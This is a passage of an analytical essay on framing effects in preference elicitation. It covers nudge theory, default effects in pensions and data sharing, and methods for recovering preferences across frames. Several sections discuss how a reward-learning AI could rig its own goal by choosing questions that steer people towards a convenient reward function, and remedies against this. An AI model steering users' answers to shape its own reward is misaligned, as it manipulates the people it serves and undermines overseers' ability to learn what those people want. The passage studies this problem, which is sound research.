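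The repair still has a practical advantage, because designers can choose a default before the system knows anything about the person, publish it and let others object to it. A system that picks its framings as it goes along can tailor them to each user. But publishing a default makes the choice more open without making it neutral. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* discusses an old American survey in which 90% of people agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union when that question came first, but 66% agreed when a question about communist journalists came first. The post argues that asking for these people's "real" values is the wrong question, because many of them held loose versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and the first question brought one of the two to mind.

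On this view, there are several acceptable ways to make such values precise, and choosing among them is a value judgment. The post compares this choice to deciding whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values, which the person will probably decide while sober. A designer could let people choose their own default framing, but would then have to decide how to word the question that offers the choice.

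## The argument that rigging is unavoidable

If people often form their preferences while answering, it may seem that a reward learner cannot help rigging its own goal. The reasoning behind this suspicion has five steps and two conclusions:

1. People's answers depend on how someone asks them.
2. Someone has to choose a way of asking, and staying silent leaves a default in force.
3. No way of asking has a better claim than any other to show what people want.
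4. The learner treats the answers as settling what the reward function is.

First conclusion: the questioning policy partly settles the reward function.

5. A learner whose own score comes from that reward function gains by choosing questions that lead to a convenient one.

Second conclusion: rigging is unavoidable.

Rigging here means choosing questions because of the reward function they are likely to produce. Influence is broader and covers any effect that a way of asking has on the answer, whatever the questioner's reason for asking that way.

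The experiments on wording and order showed that step 1 holds mainly for trade-offs people have rarely made, so the remaining steps matter mainly for those trade-offs.

### Whether someone has to choose

Step 2 resembles a claim from a long dispute about public policy. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The food has to be in some order. The director could choose the order she thinks is best for the customers, choose at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order, there may be no such choice.

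Sunstein and Thaler's main real-world example is saving for retirement. In most American workplace pension plans at the time, workers had to fill in a form to join. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when workers were in the plan unless they opted out. An employer who keeps the old form is also choosing a default, because workers who do nothing could be enrolled instead. Removing the default and making everyone choose also affects enrolment, which is then higher than with the old form and lower than with automatic enrolment. Some workers would also rather not have to choose.

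A reward learner is in much the same position. A robot that doesn't ask how to trade off speed against spills still has to carry the tea at some speed, so it relies on its designer's guess instead of an answer.

Critics of Sunstein and Thaler accept that settings always influence choices, but they deny that this excuses people who influence those choices deliberately. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue, in a 2010 passage that Pedersen quotes in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices* (2022), that even when accidental influences are just as strong, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another." In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) compare the appeal to inevitability to arguing that killing is justified because everyone dies eventually.

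Pedersen replies that people who arrange choices will contribute to the outcome whatever they do, so they may consider which outcome they contribute to. Schmidt argues in *The Power to Nudge* that governments can steer people without imposing their will on them if the steering is transparent and democratically controlled.

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) separate several claims that the two sides often confuse. Paternalism is not inevitable, because the cafeteria director could arrange the food for profit or at random. Nobody disputes that settings inevitably influence people. Ivanković and Moles then argue that anyone who can predict these effects also inevitably controls them.

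Ivanković and Moles give the example of Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who knows how each possible layout will affect what people eat, including the layout she finds when she arrives. Whichever one she picks, she knows what it will do. Bill, a beginner, knows the effect of only one layout. He could avoid controlling his customers by not using that layout, so they have grounds for complaint if he uses it. In another case, Carolyn loses her job and untrained staff happen to recreate her layout. James, another expert, then takes over and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between James, who did nothing, and Carolyn, who arranged the food herself. They also think that in such cases it matters little whether the expert intends an effect or merely foresees it.

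A reward learner that picks questions by expected information gain has to predict the answer to every question it considers. If its predictions take account of wording, then like Carolyn, it can predict how its choices will influence people. It may have more control than she does, because it may be able to predict one person's answers, while she can predict only how customers behave on the whole. A learner whose predictions ignore wording is more like the untrained staff, who influence customers without knowing how.

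One possible way out is to choose the wording at random, but somebody still has to set the odds, as with the coin toss between two framings. Ivanković and Moles add that random choice is sometimes hard to imagine, as when a doctor has to explain a diagnosis. They also point out that anyone who first removes the harmful arrangements from the lottery has already begun to steer people's choices.

Another option is to help people resist framing effects. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell has pointed out that asking people for their reasons can weaken these effects. Ivanković and Moles accept this but answer that attention is limited. They describe a student who reads the cafeteria's warnings about its layout for several days, then stops noticing them when his exams approach. A system that asked someone hundreds of questions would probably run into the same limit.

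Step 2 therefore holds. Some influence is unavoidable, and a questioner that can predict its influence cannot disclaim responsibility for it. But Ivanković and Moles stress that their argument favours no particular direction of influence. Carolyn must still justify the layout she picks, and having to pick one doesn't entitle her to pick the most profitable.

### Whether some questions have a better claim

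Step 3 is too strong. A question that misstates the facts is a worse guide to what someone wants than an accurate one. The same is true of a question that leaves out the feature the person cares about most, as the one-sided questions about headphones did in Li's simulated shop.

More than one wording can be accurate, though. Sunstein and Thaler describe patients who were far more willing to have an operation when they heard that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when they heard that 10% are dead. Both statements are true, and doctors respond to the difference too. A question could give both figures, but one would still have to come first, and complete descriptions reduce framing effects without eliminating them. It is also unclear when a description is complete. The patient could also hear about pain, cost and survival after one year, and each addition would draw attention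 to something new.

Some questions do better because they describe what each option would mean for the person. Sunstein and Thaler recount a study by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler in which employees saw the range of retirement income they could expect from each of three investment portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues, but the labels did not show which was which. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. People presumably want a pension for the retirement income, so this question seems a better guide to their preferences than the one they answered when they picked their investments.

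Another approach is to look for a standard outside the answers. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that people are better at agreeing on rules for rational preference than at following them. Their main example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. People often break this rule even though they accept it, so Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that, after each answer, fills in all the preferences that follow by transitivity instead of asking about them.

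This guarantees a consistent ranking, but it can increase the questioner's influence. Suppose that, if asked about each pair, someone would choose a central flat over a quiet one, the quiet one over a cheap one, and the cheap one over the central one. The method asks about two of the pairs and infers the third:

| Pairs the system asks about | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Central or quiet, quiet or cheap | Central, quiet, cheap |
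| Quiet or cheap, cheap or central | Quiet, cheap, central |
| Cheap or central, central or quiet | Cheap, central, quiet |

Any of the three flats can rank first, depending on which question the system leaves out. All three rankings satisfy the rule, so the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

Hausman raises a more general difficulty in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own preferences, with errors removed, as that standard, but behavioural economics suggests that removing the errors would not reveal a stable ranking.

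Step 3 is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which several ways of asking can pass every reasonable test and still produce different answers. The first conclusion still follows, because the choice among those ways helps determine the reward. But the questioner has less room to influence the answers than under the original step, because good objections rule out many of the questions that would change answers most.

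### Learners that allow for the wording

Step 4 describes a learner that takes answers at face value. The tea robot did this, and after ten questions about waiting it was at odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of speed. A designer could instead give the learner a response model that includes the effect of the wording, since the method of Ellis and colleagues works with any response model.

Suppose that when a question mentions the wait, people who care about speed pick the fast trajectory 95% of the time, and people who care about spills pick it 75% of the time. A fast pick is now weak evidence for speed, and a careful pick is strong evidence for spills. After the same eight fast picks and two careful ones, the odds in favour of speed are

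(0.95/0.75)⁸ × (0.05/0.25)² ≈ 0.27

The robot now rates it nearly four times as likely that the person cares about spills. The answers are the same as before, but allowing for the wording has reversed the conclusion.

The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of the wording. If the two percentages were 90% and 60%, the same answers would give odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of speed. More answers to the same question would not show which assumption is right because, as Rodemann and colleagues note, response biases do not shrink as a dataset grows. The designer needs answers to other wordings, or independent knowledge of how wording affects people. Without either, the designer's assumption largely determines the result, as the questions did before.

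In an extreme case, everyone picks the fast trajectory 80% of the time whatever they care about. A robot that accounts for this stays at even odds after every answer. It draws no false conclusion, but it still has to deliver the tea, so it must fall back on its prior or some default.

A learner that models how wording affects answers can correct a distorted report of what someone wants, but it can't undo the effect of a question that gives the person a lasting preference. Rodemann and colleagues note that people, unlike atoms, may react to the conclusions that others draw from observing them. If a conversation about waiting leaves someone really wanting their tea fast, a learner that records this preference is correct, but the question still helped determine the reward by shaping the preference. The first conclusion therefore holds in such cases even for a learner that never takes an answer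 at face value.

A learner that models the wording could also use it to steer people deliberately, because correcting for a wording requires knowing which way it pushes them. Replacing a naive learner with a better-informed one therefore carries the same risk as replacing the untrained staff with Carolyn.

### Influence without a stake

Step 5 turns influence into rigging by giving the learner a stake in the answer. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy π, before anything has happened, as

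V(π) = sum over all h of P(h | π, ξ) × [sum over all R of P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)]

The part in square brackets scores each history by the reward functions the learner adopts after that same history, so the learner can get a higher score by steering towards an easier goal.

In the example of the person who might become a banker or a doctor, the advantage of framing 1 over framing 2 is a product:

(chance of "banker" under framing 1 − chance under framing 2) × (banker's reward − doctor's reward) = (0.7 − 0.4) × (10 − 1) = 2.7

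The first factor is influence and the second is the stake. If either is zero, the system gains nothing by preferring one framing.

A survey program might read out fixed questions and pass the results to a separate robot, which acts on them. One questionnaire might push many people towards banking, and another might push them towards medicine. The process is riggable in the technical sense, since its expected result depends on which questionnaire the program uses. But nobody has rigged it if the program's score does not depend on the robot's success and its designer did not choose the wording for its effect on careers.

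One way to avoid rigging is to separate the system that asks from the system that acts. This can fail if a developer later trains the questioner on how well the robot performs, which again gives the questioner a stake in the answers. Another way is to divide each reward function by the highest score it allows, so that a perfect banker and a perfect doctor both score 1. This works only if the designer can estimate the highest score correctly.

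These remedies matter because designers may not be able to eliminate riggability. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Anyone who wants to correct a system while it runs therefore has a strong reason to limit its stake in the outcome.

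Removing the asker's stake may do little for the person answering. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes Hausman and Welch, who call shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations. A carelessly written questionnaire could reduce that control as much as one designed to manipulate.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is less worried about influence itself. Many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones, so people can reason well while being nudged. Parmer sees a separate danger in designers who count on people to reason their way towards the designers' own ends. Rigging by a reward learner would fit this description, because the person answers sensibly and honestly and the learner still ends up with the goal it steered towards.

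### A questioner that seeks only information

A learner that chooses questions purely for their information has no stake in which answer it gets, so it may seem to be a safe questioner. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the quantity it maximises as a difference:

expected information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer | reward) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function, and it is high when people find the question hard to answer. The best questions are those the person can answer with confidence but whose answers the learner can't predict.

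Bıyık and colleagues devised this method to replace volume removal, an older method that can favour very hard questions. A robot using volume removal might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They prove that a question offering two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal. Its expected information gain is zero, because a person who sees no difference answers at random, so knowing the reward function would not make the answer any easier to predict.

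So the method gives some protection against meaningless answers. But it relies on the learner's own response model, which may be wrong about why people answer as they do. The table compares four yes-or-no questions, assuming that the learner starts at even odds between two reward functions:

| What determines the answer | What the learner assumes | H(answer) | Expected H(answer given reward) | Expected gain |
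|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A settled preference | The reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The wording | The reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The wording | The wording, with a known effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, suppose mentioning the wait makes everyone pick the fast trajectory. The learner's model ignores the wording, so it predicts that people who care about speed will pick the fast trajectory and people who care about spills will pick the careful one. The learner therefore calculates that the answer will provide one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can provide. When the person picks the fast trajectory, the learner becomes certain that they care about speed, although the answer contains no information about what they care about. The second and third rows have identical numbers, so the learner has no reason to prefer the good question to the bad one.

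A learner that updated its response model would eventually correct this mistake. After enough people had all picked the fast trajectory, it would predict that answer and stop asking the question. A wording that pushes different people in different directions is harder to detect. Mentioning a banker's salary might remind some people of their debts and others of a greedy uncle. Their answers would differ, and each person might give the same answer every time they heard the same words. To the learner, these answers would look the same as answers that reflect settled preferences.

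Even a learner with a perfect response model may choose a leading question. Suppose that people are equally likely to lean towards speed or towards avoiding spills, but only half of them lean strongly enough to answer accordingly. Under a plain wording, the other half answer at random. Under the wording that mentions the wait, they all pick the fast trajectory. The expected gains are:

- plain wording: 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits
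- leading wording: 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits

The leading question is more informative because anyone who picks the careful trajectory despite it must really care about spills. The learner makes no mistake in asking it, and its objective does not favour speed. But if people tend to grow fonder of what they have chosen, as the later experiments on choice suggest, the leading questions will leave more people favouring speed than the plain wording would.

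Two features of the method could help. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "About Equal", so those without a preference can say so, although a leading question may keep them from noticing that they have none. The method also subtracts a penalty from each question's expected gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty might reflect the time a question takes or how many similar ones the person has already seen. A designer could add a penalty for influence. In the last example, an added penalty above about 0.12 bits would make the learner switch to the plain wording. The formula doesn't determine how large the added penalty should be, because that depends on how much the influence matters.

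### How much a questioning policy can settle

Even if no policy is free of influence, some influence people much more than others. Initial enrolment was 37 percentage points higher when workers were enrolled automatically than when they had to fill in a form. Sunstein and Thaler also describe car insurance in New Jersey, which came with a limited right to sue unless drivers paid extra, and in Pennsylvania, which came with a full right that drivers could give up for a lower premium. About 20% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the full right, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. But defaults have limits, and Sunstein and Thaler doubt that any presentation could get people to save 99% of their income.

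Deliberate design may reduce influence rather than increase it. Ivanković and Moles point out that customers who want a balanced diet may find the desserts very hard to resist in an unplanned cafeteria, and that a planned layout could weaken the temptation. Similarly, a designer might replace a loaded question written out of habit with one that affects the answer less.

Armstrong and colleagues count a process as riggable if the expected reward function differs at all between policies, but the size of the difference also matters and could serve as a measure of influence. With the two framings, the chance of "banker" is 0.7 under one and 0.4 under the other. If a designer allowed only framings whose chances were within 0.05 of each other, the system could gain at most 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 points by choosing between them, so it would no longer accept the 2-point loss it accepted before. Armstrong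 and colleagues leave open whether "almost unriggable" processes could be a workable compromise that is easier to specify and to modify while running.

An average can also understate how many people a framing affects, because opposite effects cancel. In the same example, the framings sway 40% of people one way and 10% the other, so the averages differ by only 30 percentage points even though the recorded career depends on the framing for 50% of people. Asking separate groups under each framing would reveal the 30-point difference but not the 50% figure. Identifying the people affected would require knowing how each person answers under both framings.

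## Recovering preferences from answers given under several framings

If the wording of a question changes people's answers, a learner can ask in several ways and compare the results. Economists have developed methods for this because they traditionally judge a policy by the preferences that people's choices reveal, and framing effects make those choices conflict. The most cautious method keeps only the rankings that hold under every framing. Others add assumptions about how framing works and try to estimate people's underlying preferences.

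### Keeping the rankings that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count option x as better for a person than option y (written x P* y) only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. This rule ranks banker above doctor for someone who picks banker under both framings of the career question, but it doesn't rank the two careers for someone whose choice changes with the framing.

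P* cannot be circular. If it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available, yet they have to choose something. The person who chose a central flat over a quiet one, the quiet one over a cheap one, and the cheap one over the central one might pick the central flat from all three. P* would then rank central above quiet and quiet above cheap, but leave central and cheap unranked, because the person would have chosen each of them when the other was available.

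If a person chooses an option from a menu under at least one frame, the rule P* never ranks another option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

This caution leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose the most that someone would pay for a keyboard ranged from $16 to $56 depending on an arbitrary number, as the averages did in Ariely's experiment. P* would rank the keyboard above $10 and below $60, but it wouldn't rank it against $30. A reward function has to score every outcome, so a learner that relied on P* would be left with a range of reward functions for this person. The range narrows as framing effects get smaller, and Bernheim and Rangel show that their method then approaches ordinary economic analysis.

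A designer can also narrow it by discarding some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel would do this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road presumably expect traffic from that side, so their choice is a poor guide to what they want. Most framing effects give no such reason to discard an answer. Patients who hear an operation's survival rate and patients who hear its death rate may all have understood the risk.

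### Comparing separate groups

To use P*, a researcher has to know how the same person would choose under each frame. Often the researcher sees each person choose only once, and asking again under another frame may not help, because the first answer can affect the second. Goldin and Reck (2018) therefore compare separate groups of people in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*.

Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. In their illustrative figures, 40% of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65% agree when they have to opt out. Let D be the frame, with 0 for opt-in and 1 for opt-out. Y(0) and Y(1) are what a given customer would do under each frame, with 1 for sharing and 0 for refusing, and Y is what the customer actually does. Y* is what the customer prefers. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

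| Assumption | In symbols | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability: the frame doesn't change what a person prefers | Y* does not depend on D | Treating a switch as an inconsistency, not as a change in what the person wants |
| Frame exogeneity: which frame people get is unrelated to how they would choose | (Y(0), Y(1)) is independent of D | Attributing the difference between the groups to the frame |
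| Consistency principle: people who would choose the same under both frames choose what they prefer | If Y(0) = Y(1), then Y = Y* | Inferring preferences from consistent choices |
| Frame monotonicity: the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction | Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for everyone | Working out how many people are consistent |

With all four in place, the rest is arithmetic. Monotonicity means that nobody shares only when they have to opt in, so the 40% who opt in would also share under the opt-out policy. The 35% who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. That makes 75% of customers consistent, and the other 25% go along with whichever default the company sets. Among the consistent customers, the proportion who prefer sharing is

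0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

The data do not show what the other 25% prefer. If none of them prefer sharing, 40% of all customers do, and if all of them prefer it, 65% do. So the proportion of all customers who prefer sharing lies between the two observed rates.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. A customer who goes against the default must be consistent, so a refusal under the opt-out policy shows a preference for privacy. Agreement under that policy is weaker evidence. 65% of customers agree, but only 40% would agree whatever the default, so the chance that a customer who agrees has a consistent preference is 40/65, or about 62%. A learner seeking firm evidence should therefore give the most weight to answers that go against the wording of its question.

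### When frames push people in different directions

Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail when a system varies its wording freely. Some customers may distrust any company that shares data by default, and so agree only when they have to opt in. The calculation above counts these people as consistent. Random assignment puts half of them under each policy, so they look like firm sharers under opt-in and firm refusers under opt-out, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

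The earlier example with two framings of a career question shows the size of the error. In it, 30% of people say "banker" under both framings and 20% say "doctor" under both, so 60% of the consistent people prefer banking. A researcher would see only that 70% say "banker" under framing 1 and 40% under framing 2. The formula gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 57%, instead of 60% because 10% of people switch in the opposite direction to the rest. It also estimates that 70% of people are consistent, when only 50% are.

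Without monotonicity, the range for the whole population widens more. Up to 35% of customers in the data-sharing example could be people who do the opposite of the default. If 35% are, only 5% share under both policies and nobody refuses under both, so the proportion who prefer sharing could be anything from 5% to 100%.

Goldin and Reck draw a surprising conclusion from this. A majority may prefer an option that most people reject under every frame anyone has observed. Suppose 55% of customers share under the opt-in policy and 60% under the opt-out policy, and that they divide as follows:

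| How the customer behaves | Share of customers | Under opt-in | Under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 35% | Shares | Shares |
| Never shares | 20% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follows the default | 25% | Refuses | Shares |
| Does the opposite of the default | 20% | Shares | Refuses |

If everyone in the last two rows prefers privacy, then 65% of customers prefer it, even though a majority shares their data under each policy. Agreement between two polls with different wordings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

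### What pension choices reveal

Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company whose pension plan Madrian and Shea had studied. On the four assumptions, the two enrolment rates (49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out) imply that 63.2% of employees were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. How much follows about the whole workforce depends on what else one is willing to assume:

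| Assumptions | Employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| The first three only | At least 35.0% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as likely as the others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent and inconsistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences | 75.0% |
| All four, and employees think past the default only when enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |
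| All four, and consistent employees have the same preferences as the others | 77.7% |

Better-paid employees were more consistent and more likely to prefer enrolment, which counts against the last row and supports the third. Enrolment was also higher under the opt-out policy in every group of employees, as monotonicity requires, although a few individuals in each group could still have responded in the opposite way.

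Another pattern suggests that the estimates reflect something real. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, and in groups where fewer people stayed that long, fewer consistent employees preferred enrolment, which makes sense for people who expect to leave.

But a consistent choice can still be a mistake. Someone who stays out of the plan under both policies because they give too much weight to money now will look like someone who prefers to stay out. Goldin and Reck accept that their method removes only the effect of the frame they varied, so any mistake people make under both frames remains.

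They also suggest learning about people who follow the frame by varying how easily it sways them. Suppose that when customers have more time to decide, 45% share under the opt-in policy and 50% under the opt-out policy. Now 95% are consistent. The extra time has made another 20% of customers consistent but has added only 5 percentage points to those who consistently share, so just a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer sharing, well below the 53% among those who were consistent before. The calculation works only if extra time makes people less susceptible to the default without changing what they prefer. If they use the time to form a preference, the calculation measures the preference they form when they have longer to think.

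### When a full model of the person is not enough

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) assumes that a person has a true ranking of the options and that a designer knows exactly how each frame distorts it. The paper shows that the designer can sometimes work out the true ranking from the person's answers, but in other cases no amount of data is enough.

In one model, a shopper looks through products in order and takes the first that is good enough. Suppose the shopper's true ranking of four products, from best to worst, is c, a, b, d, and only the top two are good enough. The shopper will take whichever of a and c comes first, so a designer who tries every order will learn that these are the top two but can never learn which is better.

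In another model, the shopper uses a search engine that displays two products on the first page and two on the second. The shopper picks the best available product on the first page and looks at the second only if nothing on the first is available. With a and b on the first page, the shopper's choices show that a beats b and that c beats d. With a and d on the first page, they show that a beats d and that c beats b. After these two frames, the designer still doesn't know whether a beats c, but a and c must be the best two, so putting them on the first page will prevent any further mistakes.

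Both shoppers would look much alike to a casual observer, since each sometimes misses the best product because of how a website arranges things. Benkert and Netzer trace the difference to a property they call frame cancellation. Let d(R, f) be the ranking that a person's choices display under frame f when their true ranking is R. The property holds when

d(d(R, f₁), f₂) = d(R, f₂)

for every ranking and every pair of frames. Imagine a second person whose true ranking is the one that the first person merely displays under frame f₁. The equation means that the two people behave identically under every frame. No set of choices could tell them apart, so the designer can never establish that one frame serves the person better than another. The shopper who takes the first good-enough product has this property. So does anyone who, faced with two options, always takes the default, like the 25% of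 customers in the data-sharing example.

Even when a ranking can be recovered in principle, recovering it may take too many questions. Observations under two or three frames are enough to recover the search-engine shopper's ranking, but in the worst case the number of observations needed grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. A real designer would also be unsure which model of the person is right.

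### Whether there is a preference under the frame

Both methods that go beyond P* assume a preference that the frame does not affect. Goldin and Reck build this assumption into their notation by writing Y* without a D, and Benkert and Netzer start with a true ranking that frames distort. On the view that people construct preferences, those whose answers change with the frame have no preference independent of it.

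Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) attack the assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term "preference purification" for the attempt to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that economists who use this approach model each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists study how the shell distorts choices, but they don't explain how the agent inside arrives at consistent preferences.

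One example is the gap between owners' and non-owners' prices for a mug. In one experiment, the median was $7.12 for students who already had the mug and $3.12 for students who chose between the mug and money. The difference in wording is a poor reason to more than double the price, but the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

To test what removing errors would achieve, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall for someone with Joe's tastes. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. If rationality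 somehow required him to have a fixed preference, he could make one up, but it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all along.

The argument doesn't rule out purification in every case. Infante and colleagues accept it for energy tariffs, where suppliers sell exactly the same product and customers sometimes fail to pick the cheapest deal. Unlike cake and fruit, tariffs can be ranked objectively, by price, and everyone can be presumed to want to pay less.

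*The Econ within or the Econ above*, one defence of the approach, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It bases its account on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. This avoids the strange psychology, but as the example of the three flats showed, there may be several ways to make someone's attitudes fit together.

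Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, concedes much of the criticism and puts it as a dilemma. If purified preferences are actual mental states, then everyone whose choices are inconsistent is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible for many framing effects. If they are instead what the person would want under better conditions, they may not reflect what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything would have no wish to read and learn, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books.

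Thoma nevertheless thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives, because it doesn't require people to have a complete ranking of their options. If a customer never chooses liquorice, wherever the cafeteria puts it, an economist can respect that. If the customer's choice between chocolate and bananas depends on the layout, the economist can accept that there is no answer about which the customer prefers. Thoma also notes that Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, agrees with psychologists that people construct preferences by reasoning from more basic attitudes. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers further criticisms from Sugden.

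This seems right, and part of Goldin and Reck's method survives for the same reason. They note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting can stop after the first calculation. In the data-sharing example, 40% of customers would then prefer sharing, 35% would prefer privacy, and 25% would have no preference to report. The meaning of the range from 40% to 65% depends on whether that 25% have hidden preferences. If they do, the range expresses ignorance, and better data might narrow it. Otherwise, better data can't narrow it because there are no hidden preferences to discover.

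We cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has a preference that the framing hides or no preference at all. Someone who prefers privacy but always accepts the default makes the same choices as someone who has no view and always accepts it.

A frame can also create a preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who was automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. Suppose she would have become equally attached to a more expensive plan if that had been the default. Her preference would then be real under either default, but it would depend on the default, so frame separability would be false. A statistical correction that treated one of the two preferences as a distortion would override a view she sincerely holds.

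### What averaging over frames establishes

A simpler idea is to ask each question in several wordings, chosen at random, and average the answers. Random assignment guarantees frame exogeneity. The learner can also estimate how much the wording matters if it keeps the results for each wording separate. The average alone is harder to interpret.

With two frames, every inconsistent person picks each option under exactly one of them. If c is the share of people who are consistent and q is the proportion of those who prefer sharing, an even split between the frames gives

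average = c × q + (1 − c) × ½

In the data-sharing example this is 0.75 × 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 52.5%, halfway between 40% and 65%. In the pension data it is 67.5%, although 77.7% of consistent employees prefer enrolment. The average always lies between the consistent people's figure and 50%, so it correctly identifies the option most consistent people prefer, even without monotonicity, but understates the size of their majority.

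Goldin and Reck point out that this could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose a measure needs two-thirds of the vote, half the voters are consistent, and 70% of those support it. If officials print two opposing wordings on equal numbers of ballots, the measure gets 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%, or 60%, and fails.

Even the direction of the majority is reliable only when two frames are used equally often. If the internet company adds a second opt-in wording that has the same effect as the first and uses all three wordings equally often, the average becomes (40 + 40 + 65)/3, or 48.3%, and most people now seem to prefer privacy.

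It's also strange to average one person's answers, because the result might be a price nobody would give in response to either question. The average of the two prices for the mug is $5.12. That's a reasonable compromise if someone has to set a price, but averaging recovers a true price only if the two questions distort it by equal amounts in opposite directions. A designer could check that only by already knowing the true price.

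### Who decides which frames count

All these methods require deciding first what counts as a frame and what is part of the option. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it affects how much people enjoy each one.

For harder cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. Whether the person chose in the morning or the evening no longer applies when the planner decides, so it is a fact about the act of choosing. They treat such facts as frames, but accept that other analysts may distinguish frames from options differently.

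The line is especially hard to draw when a frame carries information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (2018) that constructing a preference can be reasonable, and that the usual tests of rationality wrongly assume that the context gives people no relevant information. An employee might take automatic enrolment as advice from an employer who knows more about pensions. Following the default would then be a sensible response to evidence. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened in the company they studied, because employees who had joined under the old policy did not move their contributions to the new default rate. A chatbot's users may be more inclined to read its wording as a hint, since it may well have more information than they do.

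Someone also has to decide which frames to include. Adding a frame can only remove rankings from P*. If a privacy campaigner insists on a wording that emphasizes identity theft, and nearly every customer refuses to share data under it, hardly anyone will count as consistently preferring to share. A loaded enough frame can remove almost any ranking this way, so Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. But whoever decides what counts as manipulation then has a large influence on the result.

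Bernheim and Rangel observe that when people say which of their own answers they stand by, they are making another choice in another frame, and that this choice can conflict with their other choices. Giving it priority requires a judgment that the choices alone can't support. Asking people whether they endorse that judgment raises the same problem, because their reply is also a choice made in a frame.

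### Questions that several framings can answer

Statistical correction works best when the answers can be checked against an independent standard. For example, a questioner who knows that everyone wants the cheapest energy tariff can treat any other choice as a mistake. Correction also works when most people have settled views, the framing shifts answers in a known direction, and the question is about a population rather than what each person prefers.

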